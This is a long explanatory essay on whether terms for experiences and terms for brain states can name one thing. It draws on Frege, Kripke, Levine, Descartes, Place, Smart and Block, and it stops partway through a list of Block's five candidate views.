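# Modes of presentation and the explanatory gap: can a term for an experience and a term for a brain state name one thing?

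## What are sense, reference and the explanatory gap?

A mode of presentation is a way of encountering or identifying a thing, and one thing can have several. Venus shines in the west after sunset and in the east before sunrise. Early observers called it "Hesperus" in the evening and "Phosphorus" in the morning, not knowing that both were the same planet. The explanatory gap is that even a complete set of physical facts does not seem to explain why an experience such as pain feels the way it does.

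Both ideas figure in the debate over physicalism, or materialism, the view that everything is physical, including experience. Our idea of pain seems unrelated to our idea of a brain state, since nobody could discover neurons by reflecting on how a headache feels. Some philosophers infer that pain is something more than the workings of the brain. Since the 1950s, physicalists have replied that two terms can differ in meaning and still name one thing, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do, and that "pain" and some term from neuroscience may be another such pair.

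### Frege's puzzle

The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle in 1892, in an essay whose title translates as "On Sense and Reference". His example was "the morning star" and "the evening star", which later philosophers often replace with the old names "Phosphorus" and "Hesperus". Anyone can tell that "Hesperus is Hesperus" is true just by reading it, but astronomers had to study the sky to find out that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If a name contributes nothing to a sentence except the thing it names, both sentences say that Venus is Venus, and they should have the same meaning. They evidently do not, since a person can learn something from the second and nothing from the first. The puzzle also arises where no observation is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* gives the example "117 + 136 = 253", which takes some arithmetic to establish, while "117 + 136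 = 117 + 136" takes none.

Frege's solution was to give each term two semantic features, a reference and a sense. The reference is the thing the term picks out. The sense is what a competent user of the term grasps, and it contains a mode of presentation of the referent. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses. The truth of an identity statement depends only on the references of its terms, but whether it is informative also depends on their senses. A true identity statement such as "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can therefore tell someone something new.

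The same distinction clears up a difficulty about belief. Swapping two names for one object does not normally turn a truth into a falsehood, so if Hesperus is a planet, Phosphorus is a planet. Yet a person can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is. Frege proposed that terms inside a report of belief refer to their ordinary senses. The two names have different senses, so swapping them can change whether the report is true. This change is evidence about how the believer thinks of Venus, not evidence that there are two planets.

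Frege left it unclear how a sense picks out a referent. On a common reading, the sense of a name is a body of descriptive information that only the referent fits. The sense of "Aristotle", for example, might be "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander". The American philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this reading, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege (1848—1925)* summarises two of his objections. The first is that if "Aristotle" had that sense, "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be true by meaning alone, which it does not seem to be. The second is that many people can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman by name although they know nothing that would distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann. These objections challenge the claim that senses are descriptions, but not the more modest claim that people can think of one thing in several ways. Zalta (2001), in *Fregean Senses,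 Modes of Presentation, and Concepts*, observes that even philosophers who hold that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses appeal to modes of presentation when they analyse reports of belief.

### Concepts and properties

"Hesperus" names an object, whereas "pain" and "water" are general terms, and the dispute about experience is mostly about properties, the features that things have or lack. Frege extended his distinction to predicates, but he used "concept" for what a predicate refers to, which is closer to what philosophers now call a property. In current usage, concepts are what people think with. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call them "the building blocks of thoughts". Someone who thinks that water is wet has a concept of water, but the river has the property of being water whether or not anyone thinks about it.

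Frege's standard for sameness of reference is also too lax for the question about pain. On his account, two predicates have the same reference whenever they are true of exactly the same things. If all and only the creatures with hearts have kidneys, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" differ only in sense. Most philosophers today would say that these are two properties, since an animal could surely have had a heart and no kidney. This matters because someone who thinks that pain is not physical can accept that pain and a certain brain state always occur together. The physicalist makes the stronger claim that pain and the brain state are a single property of which people have two concepts.

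Hilary Putnam gave this distinction its standard form for the philosophy of mind. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) took temperature as his model. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, the average energy of motion of a body's molecules. But the two concepts differ, since a cook can know that the stove is hot without having heard of molecules. Rudolf Carnap had treated concepts and properties as the same. Putnam objected that two terms could then stand for one property only if they were in some sense synonyms, which would make the physicists' discovery about temperature false. He applied the same point to pain. I can know I am in pain without knowing that I am in a given brain state, which shows that I have two concepts but doesn't settle whether there are two states.

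Putnam did not think that pain is a brain state. He thought it more plausible that pain is a functional state, which an organism is in by virtue of how its sensory inputs, internal states and behaviour are connected. A mammal and an octopus could therefore share it despite having very different brains. The distinction he used removes an objection to identifying pain with a brain state, but it gives no reason to believe that pain is one.

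"Water" and "H2O" differ in sense but refer to the same thing, as do "temperature" and "mean molecular kinetic energy". A child who has never heard of hydrogen can think of water as the stuff that falls as rain and comes out of taps. The child could not reason from that concept alone to H2O, nor could a chemist reason from the concept of H2O alone to the idea of what falls as rain. Two concepts are conceptually independent when no one could reason from either one alone to the other. Terms can differ in sense without expressing independent concepts. "117 + 136" and "253" present the same number in different ways, but anyone who grasps both can get from one to the other by calculating. Concepts of experience and concepts of the brain seem to be independent in the same way as those of water and H2O, and perhaps more thoroughly.

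### Knowledge and necessity

A truth is a priori if a person can know it by reasoning alone, as with "117 + 136 = 253". It is a posteriori if knowing it takes observation, as with "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Whether a truth is necessary or contingent depends instead on how things could have been. A necessary truth, such as the same sum, holds in every possible situation, or "possible world". A contingent truth holds but might not have. It is contingent that Hesperus is the brightest object in the evening sky after the Moon, because cosmic dust might have dimmed Venus and left Mars brighter.

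Kripke argued, against a long-held assumption, that some necessary truths are not a priori. His argument uses the notion of a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Hesperus" is rigid. When we consider what would have happened if dust had dimmed Hesperus, we are still talking about Venus. The description "the brightest object in the evening sky after the Moon" is not rigid, because in that situation it picks out Mars. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both rigid names for Venus, so they pick out the same thing in every possible situation in which Venus exists. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is therefore necessarily true, although it took astronomy to discover it.

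It still feels as though Hesperus might have turned out to be a different body from Phosphorus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*, Kripke replies that this "might" expresses ignorance. Before anyone has proved a theorem of geometry, one can say that it might or might not turn out to be true, yet if it is true, it could not have been false. Some philosophers dispute the label "a posteriori" for such identities. If a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and "Hesperus is Hesperus" express the same proposition, which is knowable without astronomy. But even on that view, one can hold that people need observation to find out that the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true, which is the point that matters for the comparison with pain.

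Philosophers commonly treat terms for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold", as rigid too. If they are right, "water is H2O" is another necessary truth that people could discover only by investigation. This gives physicalists a precedent for identifying pain with a brain state. But if they take both terms to be rigid, they must also accept that pain could not have occurred without that brain state, or the brain state without pain.

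### The explanatory gap

An experience's phenomenal properties are what it is like to have that experience, such as how pain feels or how a vivid green looks. Chalmers's *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* extends the notion to mental images and emotions, and its examples include visualising the Eiffel Tower and feeling a deep regret.

The philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the phrase "explanatory gap" for a difficulty about these properties. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared "Pain is the firing of C-fibres" with "Heat is the motion of molecules". When sharp metal pierces the skin, nerve endings respond, C-fibres fire, and the person pulls away. This account explains how pain warns of damage and prompts escape. It does not seem to explain "why pain should feel the way it does", or why the firing should feel like pain when the physiology does not rule out its feeling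 like something else. The motion of molecules, by contrast, explains everything people wanted to know about heat except how warmth feels, which raises the same difficulty. "C-fibre firing" is a placeholder for whatever brain state science finds. Replacing it with a better candidate does not obviously help because, as Polger and Sufka note, one can repeat the puzzle for every brain process and every sensation.

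Philosophers illustrate the explanatory gap with zombies, imagined creatures physically identical to conscious beings but without experience. A zombie twin of someone who has just burnt a hand would have the same nerve signals, snatch the hand away and cry out, but feel nothing. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) counts a situation as conceivable only if a priori reasoning cannot rule it out. Many philosophers accept that zombies are conceivable in this sense, but whether they are possible is a separate question. For example, a priori reasoning cannot rule out water without H2O, but such water is impossible if water is H2O.

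### Two questions

Can two terms name one thing if they present it differently? And does that difference explain why identifying pain with a brain state seems to leave something out?

The examples of Venus, water and temperature give good reason to think that terms with different modes of presentation can name one thing, though philosophers dispute whether "pain" is relevantly like the terms in those examples. Even if it is, the explanatory gap remains unexplained, because the familiar identities have no comparable gap. Venus orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does, so observers on Earth see it sometimes on one side of the Sun and sometimes on the other. Someone who understands this no longer feels that identifying Hesperus with Phosphorus leaves something out, though the two names still differ in sense. Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, makes a similar comparison between "Water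 = H2O" and "Pain = the firing of C-fibers". Neither is a priori, and both are necessary if true, but only for water can we satisfactorily explain away the impression that the identity might have been false. Since the familiar identities also involve a difference in sense, that difference can't explain the gap by itself. A physicalist who wants to explain the gap by the way people think of pain has to find something special in that way of thinking.

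Failure to find it would not refute physicalism, since an identity can be true while people lack an explanation of why it strikes them as incomplete. The main positions divide over how much to read into the gap:

- Property dualists hold that phenomenal properties are not physical properties, and they take the gap to reflect a division in the world.
- Type-A materialists, as Chalmers calls them, deny that there is any gap left after sufficient reflection, and deny that zombies are conceivable on such reflection.
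- Some philosophers grant that there is a gap at present and expect that inquiry will eventually close it.
- A posteriori physicalists, whom Chalmers calls type-B materialists, accept the gap but hold that experiences are physical all the same, although nobody can work this out from concepts alone.
- Defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy, most of them a posteriori physicalists, trace the gap to special features of phenomenal concepts, the concepts by which people think of experiences in terms of what they are like.
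- Levine held in 1983 that the gap is a real problem for materialism without showing it to be false, and has since, according to Closer to Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, moved toward strong emergentism, on which experience arises from physical systems as something genuinely new.

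## Do separate meanings or separate tests show that there are two things?

Our concepts of pain and of the brain seem independent. We also find out about the two in different ways, since someone with a headache doesn't need a scanner to know about it. Many philosophers, some of them before neuroscience existed, have concluded from facts like these that pains and brain processes are two things.

### Descartes and Arnauld

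René Descartes gave the classic version in the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. God can bring about whatever I clearly and distinctly conceive, exactly as I conceive it.
2. So if I can clearly and distinctly conceive one thing apart from another, God could make the one exist without the other.
3. If one thing could exist without the other, they are two things.
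4. I can clearly and distinctly conceive of my mind as something that thinks and takes up no space, and of body as something that takes up space and does not think.
5. So my mind is distinct from my body and could exist without it.

Descartes uses God to connect what he can conceive with what is possible. He adds that it does not matter what power would separate mind and body. Later versions of the argument usually leave God out and assume that whatever one can coherently conceive is possible.

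In the "Fourth Objections" to the *Meditations*, the French theologian Antoine Arnauld criticised Descartes's argument for dualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld*, he endorsed dualism himself, so he was objecting to the proof, not the conclusion.

Arnauld's counterexample, in Descartes's *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, is a triangle inscribed in a semicircle, with the diameter as its longest side. Such a triangle always has a right angle. Suppose a man is certain of this but doubts, or even mistakenly denies, Pythagoras's theorem that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. He clearly conceives of the triangle as right-angled without conceiving of it as having the Pythagorean property. If he reasons as Descartes does, he will conclude that God could make a right-angled triangle without that property, which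 is impossible. Arnauld suspected Descartes of the same mistake. Descartes can think of himself as a thinking thing without thinking of his body, but taking up space may still belong to his nature.

Descartes replied that he did not need to know everything about his mind, since only God can be sure of having such knowledge. He needed only to understand the mind as a complete thing, meaning a substance, which can exist by itself. He then listed three differences between the triangle and the mind. First, mind and body are substances, but the Pythagorean property is not. Second, one can understand mind without body and body without mind, but nobody can clearly understand that a triangle has the property without also understanding that it is right-angled. Third, one can think of a right-angled triangle without considering how the squares are related, but one cannot clearly conceive of it as lacking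 the Pythagorean relation. By contrast, Descartes thought one can conceive of a mind while denying that it has any bodily attribute.

The last difference matters most. The man who denies Pythagoras's theorem could learn from a proof that his supposition contradicts itself. Nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that the supposition of pain without a brain contradicts itself in a similar way. But Descartes still has to show that a supposition free of such contradictions describes a real possibility, and water without H2O is a reason to doubt this, because it is conceivable but impossible. Calling the mind a complete thing does not help him. On his definition, recognising that the mind is complete already involves recognising that it can exist without the body, which is what he set out to prove.

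### Leibniz's law

Arnauld also found a shorter argument in Descartes: I can doubt whether any bodies exist, but I cannot doubt that I exist, so I am not a body. Descartes had himself raised the worry that the things he did not yet know about might be identical with the self he knew about.

The short argument appears to rest on Leibniz's law. If a = b, then for every property F, a has F if and only if b has F. So if a has a property that b lacks, a and b are two things. For example, if the burglar has a tattoo and the butler has none, the butler is not the burglar.

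The law itself is hardly in dispute, but some arguments only look like applications of it. Here is one about Venus:

1. An ancient astronomer knows that Hesperus shines in the evening.
2. The astronomer does not know that Phosphorus shines in the evening.
3. So Hesperus is not Phosphorus.

Both premises could well be true, but the conclusion is false. Whether the phrase "known by the astronomer to shine in the evening" applies to Venus depends on how the astronomer is thinking of Venus, as we would expect from Frege's account of belief reports. The phrase therefore does not stand for a property that Venus simply has or lacks.

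Tartaglia (2013), in *Conceptualizing physical consciousness*, shows the ambiguity with a made-up case in which Venus always looks red in the evening and blue in the morning. "Hesperus always looks red" could be about how Venus looks when people see it as Hesperus. The sentence is then true, but it implies nothing about how Venus looks in the morning. It could also be about Venus itself, however people think of it. Whatever holds of Hesperus must then hold of Phosphorus, but the sentence is false, because the planet looks blue in the morning. Neither reading gives a true premise that implies there are two planets.

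The same goes for the argument "I know that I am in pain, and I do not know that my C-fibres are firing, so pain is not the firing of C-fibres," and for the claim that pain is conceivable without a brain while C-fibre firing is not. What someone can conceive depends on the concept they use, as with water and H2O.

Descartes's longer argument does not commit this fallacy. Being able to exist without a body is plausibly a property that a thing has or lacks no matter how anyone thinks of it. If his mind had that property and no body did, it would follow by Leibniz's law that his mind was not a body. The difficulty is in the step before, where he moves from conceiving of his mind without a body to concluding that it could exist without one.

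### Not seeming physical and seeming not to be physical

A related argument starts from the observation that a throbbing toothache does not seem to consist of cells exchanging electrical signals. McGinn, in *An Argument Against Materialism*, reasons that if pain were by nature the firing of C-fibres, people would learn about C-fibres by introspection (attending to their own experiences), and pain would seem "fibrous and staccato". It does not, so McGinn concludes that materialism is false.

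"Pain does not seem physical" can mean either that nothing in the feeling of pain indicates that pain is physical, or that something in the feeling indicates that it is not. Only the second would count against physicalism. Similarly, a glass of water does not look like a collection of molecules, but nothing in its look indicates that it is something else.

The philosopher David Armstrong (1968), in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism*, used a stage trick to explain why a pain seems not to be a brain process. In the trick, a performer with a black cloth over her head sits in front of a black background. The audience doesn't see her head, so they seem to see a woman without one. Armstrong argued that introspection produces a similar illusion. When people attend to a pain, they don't notice that it is a brain process, and they come away with the impression that it isn't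 one. His point was that we should expect this impression even if materialism is true, which makes it poor evidence against materialism.

McGinn's argument requires the stronger premise that anyone who knows a pain by feeling it knows its nature. The corresponding premise is false for most things. People drank water for thousands of years without knowing that it contains hydrogen. McGinn therefore needs a reason to think that introspection reveals the nature of pain when sight and taste don't reveal the nature of water.

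### Place on words and things

In the 1950s many philosophers who rejected dualism were behaviourists. They held that wanting something, for example, is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Ullin Place accepted this kind of account for wanting, believing and knowing, but not for sensations and mental images, which seemed to him to be inner processes of some kind. In 1956 he asked whether anyone who accepts inner processes must be a dualist.

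Place began *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* by conceding three points to opponents of the identity theory. People can describe their sensations without knowing that they have brains. They check statements about their sensations and statements about their brains in entirely different ways. And there is no contradiction in saying that someone is in pain although nothing is going on in their brain. Place took these facts to show that statements about sensations do not mean the same as statements about brains. In the introduction to his *Collected Papers on Brain, Mind and Consciousness* (1969), he wrote that the paper had been important for recognizing that the standard logical objections were good objections to a claim about meaning, which an identity theorist did not have to make.

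Place distinguished the "is" of definition from the "is" of composition. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" uses the first and is true because of what its words mean. "His table is an old packing case" uses the second, and one has to look at the table to find out whether it is true. One can sensibly add "and nothing else" to either sentence, but not to "her hat is red". Place proposed that "consciousness is a process in the brain" is like the sentence about the table. It is a scientific hypothesis, neither true by definition nor self-contradictory. There is also no contradiction in supposing that someone owns a table and no packing case, but nobody would infer from this that a table cannot be a packing case.

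Place saw a weakness in this comparison. The sentence about the table concerns one piece of furniture, while his hypothesis concerns every conscious state. If every table in the world were a packing case, he thought, the word "table" would come to imply "packing case", just as "red" implies "coloured". He suggested a general rule of language that applies when a kind of thing has two sets of characteristics, one of which is found in nothing else. Under this rule, the expression for the characteristics that define the kind will imply the expression for the others. If the rule had no exceptions, two logically independent expressions of this sort could never stand for characteristics that always go together. Place believed that the rule holds almost everywhere, and that this explains why the argument from independent words to independent things is so persuasive and usually gives the right answer.

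According to Place, the exception arises when people can seldom or never make both observations at once. His example was a cloud. From the ground, a cloud is a large, fleecy, semi-transparent mass that keeps changing shape. From inside, it is a multitude of tiny droplets, and people call it fog or mist. Someone close enough to see the droplets is too close to see the fleecy shape, so the two descriptions never became linked in the language. Fairy tales do not contradict themselves when they make clouds solid enough to serve purposes that no mass of droplets could serve. Yet nobody thinks that a cloud and its mass of droplets are two things in the same place. Place thought consciousness and brain processes were another such case.

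Place offered the rule as a suggestion and did not survey languages to test it. It is doubtful as it stands. If, as is usually assumed, all and only the creatures with hearts have kidneys, a surgeon can check for both organs in one operation, yet "has a heart" still does not imply "has a kidney". This does not undermine Place's conclusion, because he needed the rule only to explain why the dualist's inference usually works. If the rule has many more exceptions than he supposed, the independence of two expressions is an even weaker sign that one of the things they stand for can exist without the other.

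### Lightning and the tides

The cloud example shows that two independent descriptions can apply to one thing, but as Place himself pointed out, the brain case is different. An observer can approach a cloud and watch the fleecy mass turn into mist, and this continuity helps to establish that both views are of one thing. Nobody can move from a pain to a brain process in this way. However carefully people examine their sensations, they will not find nerve impulses crossing synapses.

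Place therefore turned to lightning, which is a motion of electric charges. Nobody can see the charges by looking harder at the flash, and scientists need instruments and theory to detect them. Place argued that correlation is not enough to entitle us to say that the flash and the motion of charges are one event. The tides rise and fall in step with the phases of the moon, but people say that the moon affects the sea, not that a record of sea levels is a record of the moon's phases.

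He answered that scientific and ordinary observations are of one event when the scientific ones, together with the relevant theory, immediately explain the ordinary ones. For example, electric charges moving through the air give off light, the light reaches the eye, and the observer reports a flash. The moon, by contrast, explains the reading on a tide gauge only indirectly, because it moves the sea and the sea moves the gauge. So to show that consciousness is a brain process, scientists would have to explain people's reports of their experiences by what is going on in their brains.

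Much depends on the word "immediately". An interactionist dualist, who believes that mind and body affect each other, can say that a brain process causes a non-physical pain, which causes the person to say "ouch". The brain process would then cause the report only indirectly, as the moon causes the tide gauge's reading. Physiologists could in principle challenge this view by tracing an unbroken path of physical causes from the injured finger to the spoken word. But an epiphenomenalist, who believes that brain processes cause experiences and that experiences have no physical effects, already expects that path to be complete and thinks that the brain process produces both the pain and the report. The brain process and the pain would be one event by Place's test, but the epiphenomenalist would still count two. The test can't settle that disagreement without a further reason to prefer one event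 to two.

### The green after-image

Place knew that physiologists tended to worry about how brain activity leads to experience, rather than about the meanings of words. He quoted Charles Sherrington, who found nothing mysterious in the chain of causes from the sun to the eye to the cortex, but could not understand the next step, at which the self sees a bright disc in the sky.

Place thought this worry came from a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy, which is to suppose that someone describing how things look is describing the literal properties of objects on a kind of internal cinema screen. For example, a person who stares at a red patch and then turns to a white wall may report a green after-image. There is no green object on the wall or in the brain, so anyone who takes the report to describe one has to place it outside the physical world.

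Place held that the person is reporting the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light, not describing a green object. He supported this by claiming that children first learn to describe the things around them, and only afterwards learn to describe their experiences, by mentioning the things that usually cause them. On this view, if someone reports that a stationary light appears to move, the physiologist only has to show that the brain process behind the report is of the sort that normally occurs when people watch a moving object.

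The argument succeeds in showing that a physicalist does not have to find anything green inside the head, if having a green after-image is an experience and the experience is not itself green. It is less successful against Sherrington's worry. Place tried to explain the report, but a zombie twin would make the same report as the person with the after-image, for the same physiological reasons. A complete explanation of why someone says that they see green therefore seems to leave open why seeing green feels as it does. The point about learning does not close the gap either. Even if people can describe their experiences only by mentioning grass and lettuce, the experiences may still have features that the descriptions leave out.

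Place would not have accepted that anything was missing. He called phenomenal properties "mythological", and Tartaglia defends him on this point. If you close your eyes tightly, you may seem to see a red patch on a black background. Tartaglia grants that you are then in a state of seeming to see red, and that this state is physical if physicalism is true, but denies that the redness is a property of the state. Tartaglia thinks people go wrong when they attend to the redness, detach it in thought from their awareness of it, and treat it as a peculiar inner quality. On this account, such qualities are fictions, so physicalists don't have to explain them.

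If that is right, Sherrington's question has no answer because it rests on a mistake. But this is hard to accept, since most people who worry about the explanatory gap think that the way pain feels is among the things they know best. Pain is also a harder case than the after-image, where one can say that redness belongs to patches and walls and that the person only seems to see something red. It is much less clear what outer thing the awfulness of a toothache could belong to.

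### Feigl and Smart

Herbert Feigl reached a similar identity theory independently of Place. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967), first published in 1958, he asked how "raw feels", the psychologist Edward Tolman's term for the felt qualities of experience, are related to states of the nervous system. Feigl observed that a doctor can test for a patient's chest pain as a behaviourist would, but the patient has the pain and can report it from direct experience.

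Feigl's solution, as Closer To Truth's *Feigl's Double Knowledge of Raw Feels* explains it, was to separate evidence from reference. People apply the word "pain" to themselves because they are directly acquainted with the pain, while neuroscientists apply their terms based on observation and theory. Despite this difference in evidence, the terms can refer to one thing, as "morning star" and "evening star" do. Place later described the differences between his version and Feigl's as mainly terminological, which seems to understate them. Feigl took raw feels to be real and wanted to fit them into the physical world, whereas Place thought that talk of phenomenal properties was a mistake. Popper, in *Recent Materialist Theories*, noticed a similar contrast between Feigl and Armstrong, and credited Feigl with fully accepting that there is conscious experience.

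In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), J. J. C. Smart, Place's colleague at the University of Adelaide, defended the theory against a list of objections. The first was that an illiterate peasant can talk about aches and pains but knows nothing about the brain, so the peasant cannot be talking about brain processes. Smart replied that, by the same reasoning, a nation of late risers who had never seen the morning star could not be referring to the morning star when they said "the Evening Star".

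Another objection is that one can imagine turning to stone and still having aches and pains. Smart answered that he could also imagine that lightning is not an electrical discharge, and that the evening star is not the morning star. This shows only that the expressions differ in meaning. Smart thought that such objections get some of their force from the idea that the meaning of a word is the thing it names, an idea Frege's puzzle had already put in doubt. Like Place, he regarded the identity of experiences with brain processes as contingent, which Kripke later disputed.

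Some of Smart's objectors applied Leibniz's law properly, naming features that would distinguish two things. An after-image is yellowish-orange and has no location in physical space, whereas a brain process is inside the skull and is grey if it is any colour. Smart replied, much as Place would have, that he was identifying the brain process with the experience of having the after-image, not with the after-image itself. The experience is not yellowish-orange. Another objection was that a movement in the brain can be swift or slow, straight or circular, but it sounds absurd to say this of an experience. Smart answered that people have had no reason to talk about experiences this way, but could start to if they came to accept the theory. This is a fair reply, because an odd-sounding sentence may be true. But it relies on the theory to justify the new way of talking, so the theory needs support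 from elsewhere.

### Evidence for identity

These replies, like Putnam's distinction between concepts and properties, remove objections to the identity claim but don't support it. Two independent descriptions, checked by different methods, may describe one thing, as with lightning and electrical discharge, or two, as with the moon and the tides.

The positive case for identity starts with correlation. Damage to the brain affects experience in regular ways, and nothing similar is true of the liver. Smart considered the choice between the brain and other organs a purely empirical matter, and thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured the brain. But dualists can accept all these correlations. They can even quote Smart's remark that nobody can correlate a thing with itself, since calling sensations correlates of brain processes already treats them as something extra.

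Smart admitted that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism. He compared the dispute to one over the naturalist Philip Gosse's theory that God created the earth around 4000 BC, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts about the rocks unexplained. Smart argued that epiphenomenalism has a similar defect. It requires basic laws of nature that link sensations to arrangements of billions of neurons, whereas the basic laws that scientists have found concern simple things. Feigl had called such sensations "nomological danglers" because the laws linking them to the rest of nature would connect with nothing else.

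This is a reasonable argument if both theories account for all the facts, and Smart put it forward on that condition. A dualist will say they do not both do so, since how pain feels is one of the facts and a description of neurons does not account for it. Simplicity cannot settle whether there is something left to explain. Smart called his confidence that physics would account for everything "largely a confession of faith".

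A stronger argument turns on what pain does. It relies on causal closure, the principle that physical events have complete explanations in physical terms. The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the principle, but Popper, in *Materialism Criticized*, regarded it as the characteristic principle of physicalism. A common form of the argument is this:

1. Pain causes physical events, such as the movement of a hand away from a stove.
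2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The movement of the hand does not have two separate sufficient causes, one physical and the other not.
4. So pain is a physical cause of the movement, and not something additional to it.

Unlike a list of correlations, the argument leaves no causal role for a separate, non-physical pain. Its opponents must each reject a premise. Epiphenomenalists must deny that pain moves the hand, which is hard to believe. Interactionists must deny causal closure and explain where in the nervous system physical causes are not enough. Physiologists have not found such a place, though nobody has traced every link in the chain. The remaining option is that the hand's movement has both a physical and a mental cause, each sufficient on its own. It would be a strange coincidence if this happened every time anyone felt pain.

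*Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, by Stoljar, sets out Armstrong's shorter version in two premises. The first is that mental states are, by definition, states apt to produce certain kinds of behaviour. The second, a finding of neuroscience, is that those states are states of the central nervous system, such as the firing of C-fibres. The conclusion is that mental states are physical states. Anyone who thinks that zombies are conceivable will object to the definition. A zombie would have states apt to produce the same behaviour but would feel no pain, so being in such a state does not seem to be all there is to being in pain.

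The argument from causal closure does not depend on that definition, but it shows at most that the event people call pain, which moves the hand, is an event in the brain. One event can have many properties, and they need not all be physical. A dualist could agree that there is a single event and say that it has a physical property, which moves the hand, and a phenomenal property, which makes the event painful. Smart attributed a similar objection to the philosopher Max Black, and it was the one he was least confident he had answered.

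## Does a second way of presenting something require a second property?

People can identify Venus by two of its properties, being visible in the evening and being visible in the morning. We need both properties to explain how someone could see the planet on two occasions without realising that it was the same thing.

Black's objection applies this reasoning to pain. Suppose a pain is a brain process. A neuroscientist can identify the process by its electrical activity, and the person in pain can identify it by how it feels. The process then seems to have two properties, and the second, its feel, is not one that physiologists would ever list. Physicalists would have eliminated non-physical processes but would still be committed to non-physical properties of physical processes, which is property dualism.

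As Smart put it, each term in an identity statement must refer to its object through some property. One of his examples was the property of being a yellow flash, which seems to have no place in a physicist's description. He dealt first with the colours of objects, suggesting that to call something red is roughly to say that a normal observer could easily pick it out from a heap of lettuce leaves but not from a heap of geranium petals. On this account, a tomato's redness is a power to affect what people can tell apart, and physicalists can accept such a power. But the tomato also causes an experience of red, and Black's objection applies to that experience.

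### Smart's topic-neutral reply

Smart answered that people do not mention any special property when they report an experience. Someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that "there is something going on which is like what is going on when" they are awake and looking at a real orange in good light. Place had already said that people describe experiences by comparing them with those that familiar objects cause. Smart added that the comparison is topic-neutral, meaning it leaves open whether what is going on is physical. Similarly, "someone is in the room" can be true because the doctor is in the room, even if the speaker has never heard of doctors.

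On this account, the person does think of the brain process through a second property, its resemblance to what happens when someone sees an orange. But a brain process can have that property and still be wholly physical. Smart thought this also explained why raw feels are so hard to describe. The person reports only that one thing is like another, without saying how.

Smart was unsure whether people can report a likeness without being able to say in what respect the things are alike. It seems they can. I may notice that two sisters have similar voices and have no idea what the voices share. But something about the sound still strikes me as similar. Likewise, the after-image and the orange seem to strike people as similar in how they look, which is the quality Black's objection concerns. Smart can say that the two brain processes are physically similar and that people respond to this similarity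 without knowing what it is. This would explain how people make the right reports.

The usual complaint about the report "something is going on in me like what goes on when I see an orange" is that it leaves out the feel. A zombie could say this truthfully. So could someone whose colour experiences had always been swapped, with oranges looking to them the way the sky looks to everyone else. If the report is true of both of them and of an ordinary person, it does not capture what the ordinary person knows about the after-image.

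In *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson*, Smart (2006) still called the topic-neutral idea "absolutely vital" to the identity theory, because he thought property dualism would follow without it.

### Two kinds of mode

The American philosopher Ned Block wanted to answer Max Black's objection as a physicalist without denying the felt quality of experience. He did so in a draft, *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, and published the finished essay in 2006 as "Max Black's Objection to Mind–Body Identity". His main opponent was Stephen White, who had turned the objection into a detailed argument.

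Block uses "Q" for a particular feel, such as the feel of the pain I have now. The physicalist claims that Q is a certain kind of brain activity, say an oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus (a placeholder, like "C-fibre firing"). The claim is about properties, not only about events.

Block calls a view deflationist if it holds that one can analyse consciousness by reflection alone, in terms that do not mention feelings, such as the causes and effects of mental states. Phenomenal realists deny this. White's argument is meant to show that phenomenal realists cannot be physicalists. He used it in 1983 to support deflationism and later to support dualism.

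For Block, modes of presentation are meant to explain how a rational person can be mistaken, as when someone believes that Mark Twain wrote *The Gilded Age* and that Samuel Clemens did not. Block follows White in distinguishing two senses of the term. A cognitive mode of presentation is what the thinker has in mind, roughly the concept. A metaphysical mode of presentation is the property by which the concept picks out its referent. For "Hesperus", the cognitive mode is something like the phrase "the evening star" as the astronomer understands it, and the metaphysical mode is Venus's property of being visible in the evening.

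Black's objection moves from a difference in concepts to a difference in properties, and it is not obvious that this step is always justified. Imagine someone who has heard the name "Paderewski" on two occasions and mistakenly thinks it belongs to two people. All they remember in each case is that Paderewski is famous. They would learn something if told that Paderewski is Paderewski. As Block puts it, they have two mental files for one man, though the files contain the same information. Do they also think of him by two properties? One could say they do, such as being the man whose name they heard the first time and being the man whose name they heard the second time. Block, discussing a similar case, thinks there is no correct answer.

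Either answer weakens Black's reasoning. If such properties don't count, a person can think of one thing in two ways without two properties to explain it. If they do count, the second property may be too trivial to threaten physicalism. So Black's objection has to rest on the particular way one of our two concepts of pain presents it, not just on our having two concepts.

Block makes a related point. I can think of my pain as "the feeling that began at five o'clock", which picks it out by when it began, and nobody supposes that this property is non-physical. The difficulty arises only when I think of the pain in terms of how it feels. Replacing this concept with another concept of pain does not answer Black's objection.

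### Five candidates

Let M be the property by which I pick out Q when I think of it in terms of how it feels. Block considers five views about M and gives the case against each:

- M is mental. The physicalist then has to say that M is also physical, perhaps a brain property called B53. But nobody could work out a priori that M is B53, so by Black's reasoning there must be a further mental property by which people think of M, and the same question arises about that one.
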